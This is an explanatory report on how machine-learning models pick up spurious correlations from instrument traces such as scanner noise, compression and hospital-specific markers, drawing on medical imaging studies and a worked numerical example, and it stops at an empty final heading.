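# Why AI systems that learn spurious correlations fail when measuring instruments change, and how data collection can guard against it

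## Instruments, spurious correlations and shifts in data

During training, an algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, and the model can use anything in the inputs that correlates with those labels. Most inputs are measurements, such as X-ray images, blood counts or sound recordings, and they carry traces of the instruments that made them. If those traces correlate with the labels, the model can learn to rely on them as well as on the thing measured. When someone later replaces the instrument, the model loses the accuracy that depended on those traces, often without any visible fault. The best evidence on this failure comes from medical imaging.

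In an invented example, a hospital has two X-ray machines. The emergency department, where most of the pneumonia patients arrive, uses an old machine that leaves a faint grain in every image. The outpatient clinic has a newer machine that produces clean images, and most of its patients don't have pneumonia. Engineers train a model to detect pneumonia and test it on new images from the same two machines. It does very well, partly because it uses the grain as a sign of pneumonia. A year later, the emergency department installs a new detector that produces clean images. The patients are the same as before, the radiologists like the new images and the software runs normally. But the model starts to miss pneumonia cases, because the grain that used to raise their scores is gone. The engineers' test did not reveal this problem because all its images were taken before the detector was replaced.

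*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes a similar real case, from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia detection at three American hospitals. The model had learned to pick out a small metal token that technicians place on the patient at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position was a clue to which hospital the image came from, and so to how common pneumonia was there.

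### From the patient to the model's input

A medical image is an imperfect measurement of anatomy that nobody observes directly. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) bases its account of failing models on that idea. To make a chest radiograph, for example, an X-ray tube sends a beam through the patient, whose tissues absorb it unevenly. A detector turns the remaining radiation into electrical charge and then into numbers. The tube voltage and the exposure, which a technician or an automatic control chooses, affect both the contrast and the noise. The manufacturer's software then suppresses noise, sharpens edges and applies a contrast curve to suit human eyes. The hospital's archive may compress the file, and another program usually shrinks the image to the size the model accepts and rescales its brightness.

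The *measurement pipeline* is everything between the thing measured and the model's input: sensor, settings, vendor processing, compression, storage and coding. Coding matters most for data other than images. A laboratory result reaches a model in whatever units and categories the record system uses, and a new record system can change these even if the laboratory's methods stay the same. Similarly, a software update can alter every radiograph without any change in hardware. Outsiders cannot inspect some of these stages. The preprint of the same article, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), gives a "proprietary image post-processing pipeline" as an example of something an analyst may need to include in a causal account of the data even if nobody can measure it.

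The measurement pipeline determines how a case looks in the data, but not whether the case is included or who decides its label. The *data-generating process* is the full chain of causes that determined which cases entered a dataset, how instruments measured them, and how people or laboratory tests labelled them. Castro and colleagues use the term more narrowly and put the selection of cases under "data-gathering". Their distinction is useful for diagnosis, but this report uses the wider term because anyone who receives a finished dataset receives the result of both and needs to know about both. In the invented hospital, the grain that came from the measurement pipeline appeared in the sick patients' images because the wider process had assigned those patients to the grainy detector.

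### What makes a correlation spurious

Grain correlates with pneumonia in that hospital, but this is not a discovery about pneumonia. Researchers commonly call such a link a *spurious correlation*, but they disagree about what "spurious" means.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when no causal relationship lies behind it. Some recent work on AI keeps this sense, including *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) and *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which deals with the stored memories of AI agents. Most machine-learning papers use the term differently. Bell and Wang coded 287 of them by the reasons given for objecting to a correlation, allowing several reasons per paper. In 126 papers (44%) the objection was that the correlation would not generalize to new data, in 104 (36%) that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) that it was harmful, and in 53 (18%) that it was unlike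 anything a human would use. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on a causal definition. The papers were found by keyword search and the counts cover only reasons given in print, so they are better evidence of how researchers use the term than of what they would say if asked directly.

Sometimes a single text uses both senses of "spurious". *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes spurious correlations as "correlations that do not imply causation", but its abstract calls features spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. The survey's later version, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives the same reason.

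The two senses apply to different correlations. In an example from Bell and Wang, tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable, and a model could use it to predict tides fairly well. Chest drains are the opposite case. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, so the condition causes the drain to be there. Seah and colleagues (2021) point out that the two are strongly correlated in many training sets, and that models that score well on a whole test set do worse on patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain. Most of these patients have not been treated yet.

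Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal sense of "spurious" directly. For each prediction task, they compared models trained only on features that causally influence the target with models trained on every available feature. The models with all the features were more accurate on every task, in both the original setting and the new one, and the causal models lost at least as much accuracy between settings. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the experiment never checked whether the causal features had a stable relationship with the target. Several did not, while some non-causal features did. This objection defends part of causal theory, but it does not make "not causal" a good practical warning sign, because on either reading, knowing whether a feature is causal is not enough to tell whether it will help a model in a new setting.

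Stability is therefore the better guide for a model that has to keep working after a change of scanner, but it has to be defined over specific data. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who demand generalization rarely specify to which data, and since no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, an unlimited demand would make all of them spurious. For instruments, we can require that the correlation hold on the devices and settings with which the model will be used. But engineers cannot test a model on a scanner that nobody has built yet, so they also need grounds for suspecting a correlation in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) offers one by defining a correlation as spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is not relevant to the intended task. Combining these two ideas, we can define a spurious correlation as an association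 between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but does not reflect the thing to be predicted and need not hold elsewhere. Causal knowledge is still useful because it gives reasons to expect that an association will last or break. For example, image grain depends on the detector, so an association between grain and the label should break when the detector is replaced.

Under this definition, even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The formal definition by Ye, Zheng and colleagues requires the spurious attribute to occur with more than one label, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects this restriction. For example, if every sick patient in a dataset went through one scanner and every healthy patient through another, the scanner would match the label perfectly but be useless for predicting illness at another hospital. The same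 paper separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds do appear against water more often than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature that occurs only on the waterbird pictures is correlated with the label only because of how the pictures were collected. The paper calls a model's reliance on either kind of correlation a *shortcut*.

People cannot identify spurious correlations from the data alone. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy model of language to show that a feature can correlate with the label even when changing the feature would not affect the label, and that changing a feature can affect the label even when the two are uncorrelated. Eisenstein concludes that people must use domain knowledge to find the correlations that pose a real threat.

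### Scanner, patient and selection in one diagram

Castro and colleagues represent such knowledge as a causal diagram. An arrow from A to B means that setting A to different values, with everything else held constant, would change the probabilities of B's values. When a laboratory has confirmed the diagnosis, the condition (*Y*) affects the patient's true anatomy (*Z*), which affects the image (*X*), so the arrows run *Y* → *Z* → *X*. The scanner has an arrow to the image but not to the anatomy, because a new scanner changes the image without changing the body. Another variable, *S*, records whether a case enters the dataset. Anything that influences selection has an arrow to *S*, such as the image if staff discard noisy scans, or the condition if the hospital admits only sick people.

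Without selection, the diagram splits the joint probability of condition, anatomy and image into three factors:

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z | Y) · P(X | Z)

Each factor stands for a separate mechanism, and each can change by itself between training and use:

- *Prevalence shift* is a change in P(Y). The condition becomes more or less common, or the dataset contains a different balance of sick and healthy people.
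- *Manifestation shift* is a change in P(Z | Y), where the same disease takes a different form in the body.
- *Acquisition shift* is a change in P(X | Z). The same body yields a different image because the scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol has changed, while the population and the true labels stay as they were.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) models an image as x = f(z), where z is the hidden reality, and describes acquisition shift as a change in f caused by new equipment.

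*Population shift* is a change in P(Z) caused by differences in age, sex, diet or genes. Castro and colleagues use this term only for tasks where the label comes from the image, as when a radiologist outlines a tumour. To distinguish these tasks from the other sort, they ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing could change the outline but not a biopsy result. For outlines the arrows run *Z* → *X* → *Y*, and these tasks also risk *annotation shift*, in which different annotators would label the same image differently.

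*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* is less strict, and applies all five types of shift to one diagnostic task. Patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke, where the training data came from, and patients in a dataset from iCAD were older. The study classifies these age differences as population shift. The share of malignant cases also differed, at 27 of 103 at Emory, 36 of 78 in the Duke test set and 447 of 449 at iCAD. Because prevalence varied so much, a drop in performance between such sites is weak evidence about the effect of the scanners alone.

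The terms for these shifts also vary. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) classifies acquisition shift as *covariate shift*, a general term for a change in the inputs that leaves P(Y | X) intact. But P(Y | X) can change when the scanner does. In the invented hospital, clean images came mostly from people without pneumonia until the scanner was replaced.

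The diagram also shows why many device traces are harmless. A *device trace* is a pattern in the data that reveals the instrument or its settings. If the scanner's only arrow points to the image, knowing which scanner was used gives no information about who is ill, however obvious the trace. The trace becomes a predictor when another path connects the scanner to the condition, through a common cause such as the hospital or through selection that depends on both. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model trained on images from a research scanner with a strong 3-tesla magnet, mostly of younger men. A clinic then uses the model with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners and patients of other ages. The scanners and the patients have both changed, and the model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

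### Scores, thresholds and counting errors

A model of this kind gives each case a numerical *score* and flags the case if the score exceeds a preset *decision threshold*. The figures in this table are invented and describe 1,000 people in a cancer screening programme, 10 of whom have the disease.

| | Has cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold (flagged) | 8 | 99 | 107 |
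| Score below threshold | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sick people the model flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people it does not flag, 891 of 990, or 90%. The *recall rate* in screening is the share of all participants called back for further tests. If the clinic calls back everyone the model flags, that is 107 of 1,000, or 10.7%. (Machine-learning papers often use "recall" to mean sensitivity.) A lower threshold would catch more of the ten cancers but also cause more false alarms.

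Two other measures do not depend on the threshold. The *AUC*, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The table's 10 sick and 990 healthy people form 9,900 pairs, so an AUC of 0.92 would mean that the sick person scores higher in 9,108 of them. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model gives 200 people a 2% chance of cancer, about four of them should turn out to have it. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it would stay at 0.92 if a new detector added the same amount to every score, but calibration would get worse and more healthy people could cross the threshold.

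A prevalence shift produces a different pattern in the same table. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 have cancer instead of 10, while the scanner and the appearance of the disease stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity remain at 80% and 90%. The model now flags 16 sick people and 98 healthy ones, the recall rate rises to 11.4%, and predicted probabilities that were correct before are now too low. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, lists recalibration, the decision rule and the assessment of performance as the stages that need the most care under such a shift.

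A clinic that sees only its recall rate go up cannot tell which of these changes caused the rise. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a change in image characteristics can move a model's outputs much as a change in prevalence does, but that the two need different remedies. Recalibrating the outputs often corrects a prevalence shift easily, but it can make calibration much worse if the real cause is a new scanner.

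## How an instrument marks its data and how the mark comes to predict the answer

Almost any digital instrument leaves traces that a model can detect. Whether those traces correlate with the right answer in the training data depends on which patients went to which machine and how researchers assembled the dataset.

### How images acquire device traces

The detector leaves the first traces. X-ray photons arrive at random, and the typical error in a count is about its square root. A pixel that should receive 10,000 photons is typically off by about 100, or 1%, while one that should receive 100 is off by about 10, or 10%. The amount of noise therefore depends on the exposure and on how efficiently the detector captures photons. Pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity, and some detector materials let the signal spread to neighbouring pixels, which makes the noise blotchy instead of fine. Manufacturers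 correct for these effects, but what remains differs between devices.

CT scanners add another stage, in which software calculates each slice from X-rays measured at many angles. This *reconstruction* includes a filter, which staff choose to suit the examination. A sharp filter brings out fine detail in bone but amplifies noise, whereas a smooth filter suppresses both. The same scan can therefore produce two images with different grain.

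Sharpening leaves a more regular pattern. A common method, the unsharp mask, compares an image *I* with a blurred copy of itself and exaggerates the difference:

sharp(I) = α · I + (1 − α) · blur(I)

If α is 1, nothing changes. Suppose a bright area with pixel values of 110 borders a darker one with values of 100, and blurring turns the two pixels at the border into 107 and 103. With α = 2, the brighter pixel becomes 2 × 110 − 107 = 113 and the darker pixel becomes 2 × 100 − 103 = 97. The step between them has grown from 10 to 16, and a thin bright line now runs beside a thin dark one. People see a crisper edge, but the same pair of lines appears at every edge in the image, and their width and strength depend on the software's settings.

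JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. Lower quality settings use larger steps. The rounding discards detail that people barely notice, but it leaves a trace because the strengths are bunched at multiples of the step. JPEG files can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Resizing leaves traces too, because the software calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, and different weights smooth the image by different amounts.

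People miss most of these patterns because each is tiny at any one point, but a computer can add them up over the whole image. Even a small image, 224 pixels on each side, has 50,176 pixels. If we could subtract the anatomy and treat the remaining noise in each pixel as independent, that would be enough to estimate the noise level to within about 0.3%. Images from two scanners whose noise differed by 2% would look identical to a radiologist, but a simple calculation could tell them apart. Real anatomy makes the task harder, but a model has thousands of images to learn it from.

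### What image encoders retain

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether modern image models keep such traces. They studied 47 *visual encoders*, networks that turn an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the image inside the model. Many of these encoders are *foundation models*, large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Engineers often leave such an encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its embeddings, so any trace in the embeddings is available to every classifier trained on them.

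The encoders fall into three groups. Developers trained 24 of them, including several versions of CLIP, to match images with their captions. Another 11 learned to name objects by training on labelled photographs. The remaining 12 learned without labels, largely by comparing altered copies of the same image, an approach called self-supervised learning.

In their first experiment, Ramos and colleagues processed photographs in different ways and trained a linear classifier to recognise the processing from each image's embedding. They used six JPEG settings, three levels of sharpening, three sizes and four resizing methods, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time for compression, 33% for sharpening and for size, and 25% for resizing method. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the classifier was more than 80% accurate for compression, sharpening and size when it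 used embeddings from caption-trained encoders. Resizing method was the hardest to recognise, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above chance.

Nobody can change the camera after a photo has been taken, so the researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photos with their camera data. A classifier might guess the camera from the subject, for example if bird photographers favour certain lenses. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each image, which left the encoders unable to support object recognition. They also made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test photos. From the remaining border, the classifiers still predicted the manufacturer, exposure, aperture and other settings well above chance. With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. Classifiers using caption-trained encoders were right more than 20% of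 the time with every encoder, and more than 30% with some. They could not reliably identify a camera, but they had only the border to work from.

Accuracy was higher when the researchers left the images uncovered. They suggest that certain cameras and settings are associated with certain subjects, which a classifier can use. The larger visible area probably also helped, because it contains more of the camera's traces.

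The next question was whether these traces affect the recognition of objects. Ramos and colleagues gave each test image the label of the training images with the most similar embeddings, using the ten nearest for ImageNet and the single nearest for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They then varied how the training images had been processed:

| Arrangement | Training images with the correct label | Training images with other labels |
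|---|---|---|
| All-same | Processed like the test image | Processed like the test image |
| All-diff | Processed differently | Processed differently |
| Pos-same | Processed like the test image | Processed differently |
| Neg-same | Processed differently | Processed like the test image |
| Uniform | Processed at random | Processed at random |

The all-same arrangement is the baseline because its processing gives no clue to the label. The all-diff and uniform arrangements usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy changed much more when processing was correlated with the label, rising when matching processing indicated the correct label and falling when it indicated the wrong ones. Compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. The method of resizing made little difference to most encoders.

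All-diff resembles the usual robustness test, in which engineers alter every test image and measure the loss. Mild compression has little effect in that test, but the other arrangements show that it can matter a great deal if it correlates with the labels. Pos-same and neg-same are extreme, since they need a separate training set for every test image, and Ramos and colleagues present them as corner cases. But in some medical datasets, the source of the data has correlated almost as strongly with the diagnosis.

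To test real cameras under similar control, the researchers also took 730 pairs of photographs, called PairCams. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The smartphones mostly date from 2018 or later and the other cameras from 2014 or earlier. Given one photo as a query, an encoder had to find its partner among many others by comparing embeddings. When the wrong answers came from the partner's type of camera, some encoders ranked the partner first almost every time. When the wrong answers came from the query's type of camera, every encoder did worse, and one with near-perfect retrieval could fall below 0.85. The query and its partner were the same in both tests, so a shared camera type was enough to make photos of different objects seem more alike than two photos of the same object.

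Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to processing and camera type, followed by some encoders trained to name objects, especially those with the ConvNeXt design. Processing affected self-supervised encoders least. Ramos and colleagues suspect that the reason is *augmentation*, which means randomly altering images during training. Self-supervised training typically changes colours and blurs images heavily, and this teaches the encoder to ignore such differences. CLIP's training does not. They tested this by training a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. Augmentation greatly reduced both the trace of processing in the embeddings and its effect on object recognition, but it reduced the traces of camera settings less consistently. Augmentation can't be the full explanation, because SigLIP, another caption-trained family, retains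 less information about JPEG compression even though it is trained without heavy augmentation.

X-ray images can carry even clearer traces of the scanner that took them. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) passed 23,557 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York through an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs. The scanner was the greatest source of variation between the images. When the researchers condensed the encoder's output for each image to ten numbers, a simple classifier could use them to distinguish the two most common scanner models with an AUC of 1.00. Its AUC for fractures was 0.78. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software for finding shortcuts in medical embeddings, misreports this study as showing that the scanner predicted fractures perfectly. The study found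 that the image predicted the scanner perfectly, and whether the scanner predicts fractures depends on which patients it served.

### Sicker patients go to a different machine

A scanner can become linked with a disease in several ways. A hospital may scan its sicker patients on a different machine, or some hospitals may see more of the disease than others. Researchers may take positive and negative cases from different sources. A hospital's equipment and its patients may also change over the same years.

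The easiest of these connections to overlook is how a single hospital assigns patients to machines. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied portable chest X-rays from Mount Sinai. Staff often order portable X-rays for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Pneumonia was more common in images from the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%). A network trained to tell inpatient images from emergency department images classified all 6,254 test images correctly.

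The researchers found out why only when they inspected the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air appeared white, and those images also carried distinctive text. A pneumonia model therefore had a perfect clue to the department. The finding doesn't show how much a model would gain from that clue, but the gain within this group would probably be small because the two rates of pneumonia were fairly close.

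Badgeley and colleagues measured a model's dependence more directly in their study of hip fractures. Only about 3% of the images showed a fracture. For each fracture image in the test set, the researchers selected one image without a fracture, then measured how well the model could tell the two groups apart. The AUC was 0.77 when they selected the fracture-free images at random and 0.76 when they matched the patients by age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched by body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they added hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, the AUC fell to 0.52, no better than guessing.

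Matching has this effect because it removes the associations that a shortcut depends on. If images with and without fractures come equally often from each scanner, recognising the scanner no longer helps a model predict fractures. The hospital variables were also strong predictors. A model that used them without any images reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the images did not improve it.

But the experiment does not show how much of the drop the scanner caused, because the researchers matched many hospital variables at once. The model was also poorly suited to finding fractures, because the researchers shrank every radiograph to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced its embedding to ten numbers, which can easily erase a fine crack in the bone. They chose this design to train and compare many models quickly, not to build the best detector.

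They also applied the matching test to a hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution. Its images all came from emergency patients, whose hospital variables had weaker links with fractures, and the researchers had fewer variables to match. A strong trace in the image therefore doesn't make a shortcut inevitable, since the model's design and the patients in the dataset both affect how useful the trace is compared with the disease.

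### Hospitals differ in how much disease they see

Zech and colleagues showed that combining data from several hospitals, which researchers often do to make a model more general, can have the opposite effect. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The gap partly reflected how sick the patients were and partly how the images were labelled. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility.

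A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. On the Indiana images, which weren't used in training, its AUC was 0.815.

The combined figure was higher because the AUC compares every positive image with every negative one, including images from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the positive images in the two collections, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the negative ones. So in roughly 73% of the pairs, the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, so the rule ranks them equally, and each tie counts as half. The rule would therefore have an AUC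 of about 0.73 + 0.125, or roughly 0.86, without using any medical information. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test set and got 0.861.

One of their networks correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the metal token described earlier would therefore have left many other clues to the hospital. The researchers suggest these could include differences in image processing and compression.

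To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, the researchers built five artificial datasets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of the 20,000 had pneumonia. The datasets differed only in how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new data from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
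| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced dataset produced the worst result on new data from the two training hospitals and the best one at Indiana. Differences in prevalence clearly inflated the results at the training hospitals. The evidence that they also made the model perform worse elsewhere is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 positive images and the uncertainty ranges in the last column overlap. The direction is consistent, however, and even if the model performed no worse elsewhere, developers who believed the inflated results would overestimate its performance.

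Collections of tumour slides come from many more hospitals, some of which see unusual patients. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of more than 20,000 digital slides of 24 tumour types. Each contributing hospital freezes tissue or preserves it in formalin, stains it with two dyes and scans it. The dye recipe, staining time and scanner settings all affect the image. In six types of cancer, neural networks could identify the hospital from a slide with average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998. Standard methods for evening out the colours lowered these averages, but they stayed above 0.85 for every method and every cancer.

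The appearance of a hospital's slides can help predict outcomes when its patients' outcomes differ from those elsewhere. Among the breast cancer sites, only ILSBio and Christiana contributed mostly patients whose disease progressed within three years. Christiana's slides were also the easiest to distinguish by appearance. A network that recognised them could therefore predict progression better than average without learning anything about what makes a tumour aggressive.

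Howard and colleagues estimated the effect by comparing two ways of dividing the data. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers split a dataset into parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Slides from one hospital usually end up in both the training and test data. The second method kept all of a hospital's slides in the same part, so that no hospital appeared in both. Across 58 features of patients and tumours, the AUC was an average of 0.069 lower with the second method. Of the 56 features that had seemed predictable under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer detectable.

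Some of this loss could come from real differences between patients at different hospitals, rather than from stains and scanners. Howard and colleagues therefore ran a simulation with slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They tested whether a network could pick out 23 slides from a set of 69 patients, and varied how many of the 23 had a particular tumour type and how many had an artificial stain. When all 23 had the stain, the network found them perfectly, and the AUC was still at least 0.934 after conversion to greyscale. Recognition of the real hospitals was also near-perfect, and colour correction only partly reduced it. The researchers concluded that laboratory artefacts contribute more than biology to how well a network recognises a hospital. Consistent with this, a network given only clinical facts about the patients identified the hospital with an average AUC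 of just 0.623.

*Biased data, biased AI* (2023) confirmed that hospitals can be recognised from their slides, using a larger sample of 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. It also compared two networks with the same structure. Embeddings from the network trained on everyday photographs identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while embeddings from the one trained to classify cancers in this same collection did so with more than 86% accuracy. The second network may simply be better at describing tissue, but we would also expect this result if information about the institution had helped it classify the cancers.

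### Positive and negative cases come from different sources

When a disease is new or rare, researchers may have no single source with enough cases, so they combine data on sick people from one source with data on healthy people from another. In 2020, many teams built detectors for COVID-19 in chest X-rays this way. To test the approach, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced it in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 positive images from an online repository that had gathered them from scientific publications and websites. The negative images were the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had studied. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

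The resulting model did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked for other explanations. Simpler models lost as much. The loss also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so infections that don't show on an X-ray did not cause the loss.

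To find the clues the model was using, the researchers then mapped the most influential parts of each image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also image edges and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Such maps can suggest a cause but not prove it, so the researchers edited the images. When they swapped the side markers between a positive image and a negative one, the marker more typical of positive images raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Shifting the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds, because the patients' position differed between the two sources.

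DeGrave and colleagues trained a second model on a better-matched dataset, in which the positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region and were published by a single research team. This model also did well on new images from its own dataset and poorly on outside images. The two groups of images still differed, because the negative ones came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and they dated from different periods. The researchers also found that some shortcuts, such as those based on the patient's position, worked in both datasets, so a model can get some of its accuracy on outside data from a shortcut too.

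*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that very few of the many models that teams developed during the pandemic did well in real-world clinical tests. It explains that hidden shortcuts in the training data can cause this kind of failure.

### Equipment and patients change over the years

A single hospital can also create a shortcut by buying new equipment. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, and 500 of them show a certain disease. It then replaces its detector and, at about the same time, opens a specialist clinic that brings in more patients with the disease. The following year, 1,500 of its 10,000 images show the disease. If researchers pool the two years, 75% of the positive images (1,500 of 2,000) come from the new detector, compared with 47% of the negative ones (8,500 of 18,000). The new detector's trace now predicts the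 disease, but only because the detector and the clinic arrived at about the same time.

There is less direct evidence for this case than for the others. The studies show that X-rays contain information about their date. Badgeley and colleagues could explain 39% of the variation in scan year from hip images taken between 2008 and 2016. Changes in equipment are a plausible reason, but settings, procedures and patients also change over the years. The COVID-19 data also had a time gap. The NIH images dated from 1992 to 2015, so every negative image in that dataset was older than the disease, and any clue to an image's age was also a clue to the diagnosis. But the two sources differed in many other ways, and none of these studies separates the effect of a new device from the effect of a simultaneous change in patients.

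### Predicting beer from knees

These connections let models predict things that an image cannot show. In a 2024 study, researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained models to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the models were surprisingly accurate, and that the researchers traced this to clues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site.

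NDNR's *AI Shortcuts Create False Findings in Medical Imaging*, an article on a naturopathic news site, reports 63% accuracy for beans and 73% for beer. These figures are hard to judge on their own. If 73% of the patients drank beer, for example, a model could reach 73% accuracy by giving the same answer for everyone. But the researchers rejected chance as the explanation. A plausible explanation is that eating and drinking habits vary by region, as do the clinics and their machines.

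The researchers had only marginal success removing the shortcuts. Brandon Hill, who co-wrote the study, said that the algorithm could also learn the year an X-ray was taken, and that when the team stopped it from using one clue, it would pick up another it had previously ignored.

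## What a model learns from the instrument and what replacement does to it

When a device trace predicts the label, training gives it some weight, and that weight determines how much accuracy the model loses when the device changes. The weight is hard to measure in real images, but we can calculate it exactly in a small invented example.

### The best score uses the device

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are sick. The label *Y* is +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. Each X-ray shows a true sign of the disease, such as cloudiness in the lungs, with a measured strength of *x* = *Y* + noise. The noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so sick patients average +1 and healthy patients average −1, but the two groups overlap a lot.

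The hospital has two machines, *D* = +1 and *D* = −1, and every image shows which one took it. Most sick patients go to one machine and most healthy patients to the other, so *D* equals *Y* in 90% of the training cases. The machines do not affect *x*.

Since sick and healthy patients are equally common, the odds that a patient is sick are the product of two ratios:

P(sick | x, D) / P(healthy | x, D) = [p(x | sick) / p(x | healthy)] × [P(D | sick) / P(D | healthy)]

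The bell curves give the first ratio, exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2), which simplifies to exp(2x). The second ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 if the image comes from machine +1, and 1/9 if it comes from machine −1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and ln 9 is 2.197, so the best possible score is:

score = 2x + 2.197D

The model flags a patient when the score is above 0. The lungs of a patient with *x* = 0.5 look the same in images from both machines, but the score is 3.197 on machine +1 (a 96% probability of disease) and −1.197 on machine −1 (23%).

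In effect, the model applies a different cut-off to each machine. It flags patients on machine +1 if *x* is above −1.099, and patients on machine −1 only if *x* is above +1.099. It catches 98.2% of the sick patients on machine +1 but only 46.1% of those on machine −1. Since 90% of sick patients are on machine +1, it catches 93.0% overall. By symmetry, it also correctly classifies 93.0% of the healthy patients.

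A model that used only *x*, which we can call the *plain model*, would be right 84.1% of the time. If engineers compared it with the model that uses the device, the *shortcut model*, on held-out data from the same hospital, they would choose the shortcut model for its higher average accuracy. But in the 10% of cases where the device points to the wrong answer, the shortcut model is right only 46.1% of the time, while the plain model is still right 84.1% of the time.

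The weight on *D* depends on how often the machine matches the label. It would be 4.595 if they matched in 99% of cases, 0.405 at 60%, and zero at 50%. Balancing the machines across the labels can therefore remove the shortcut.

### Replacing the machines

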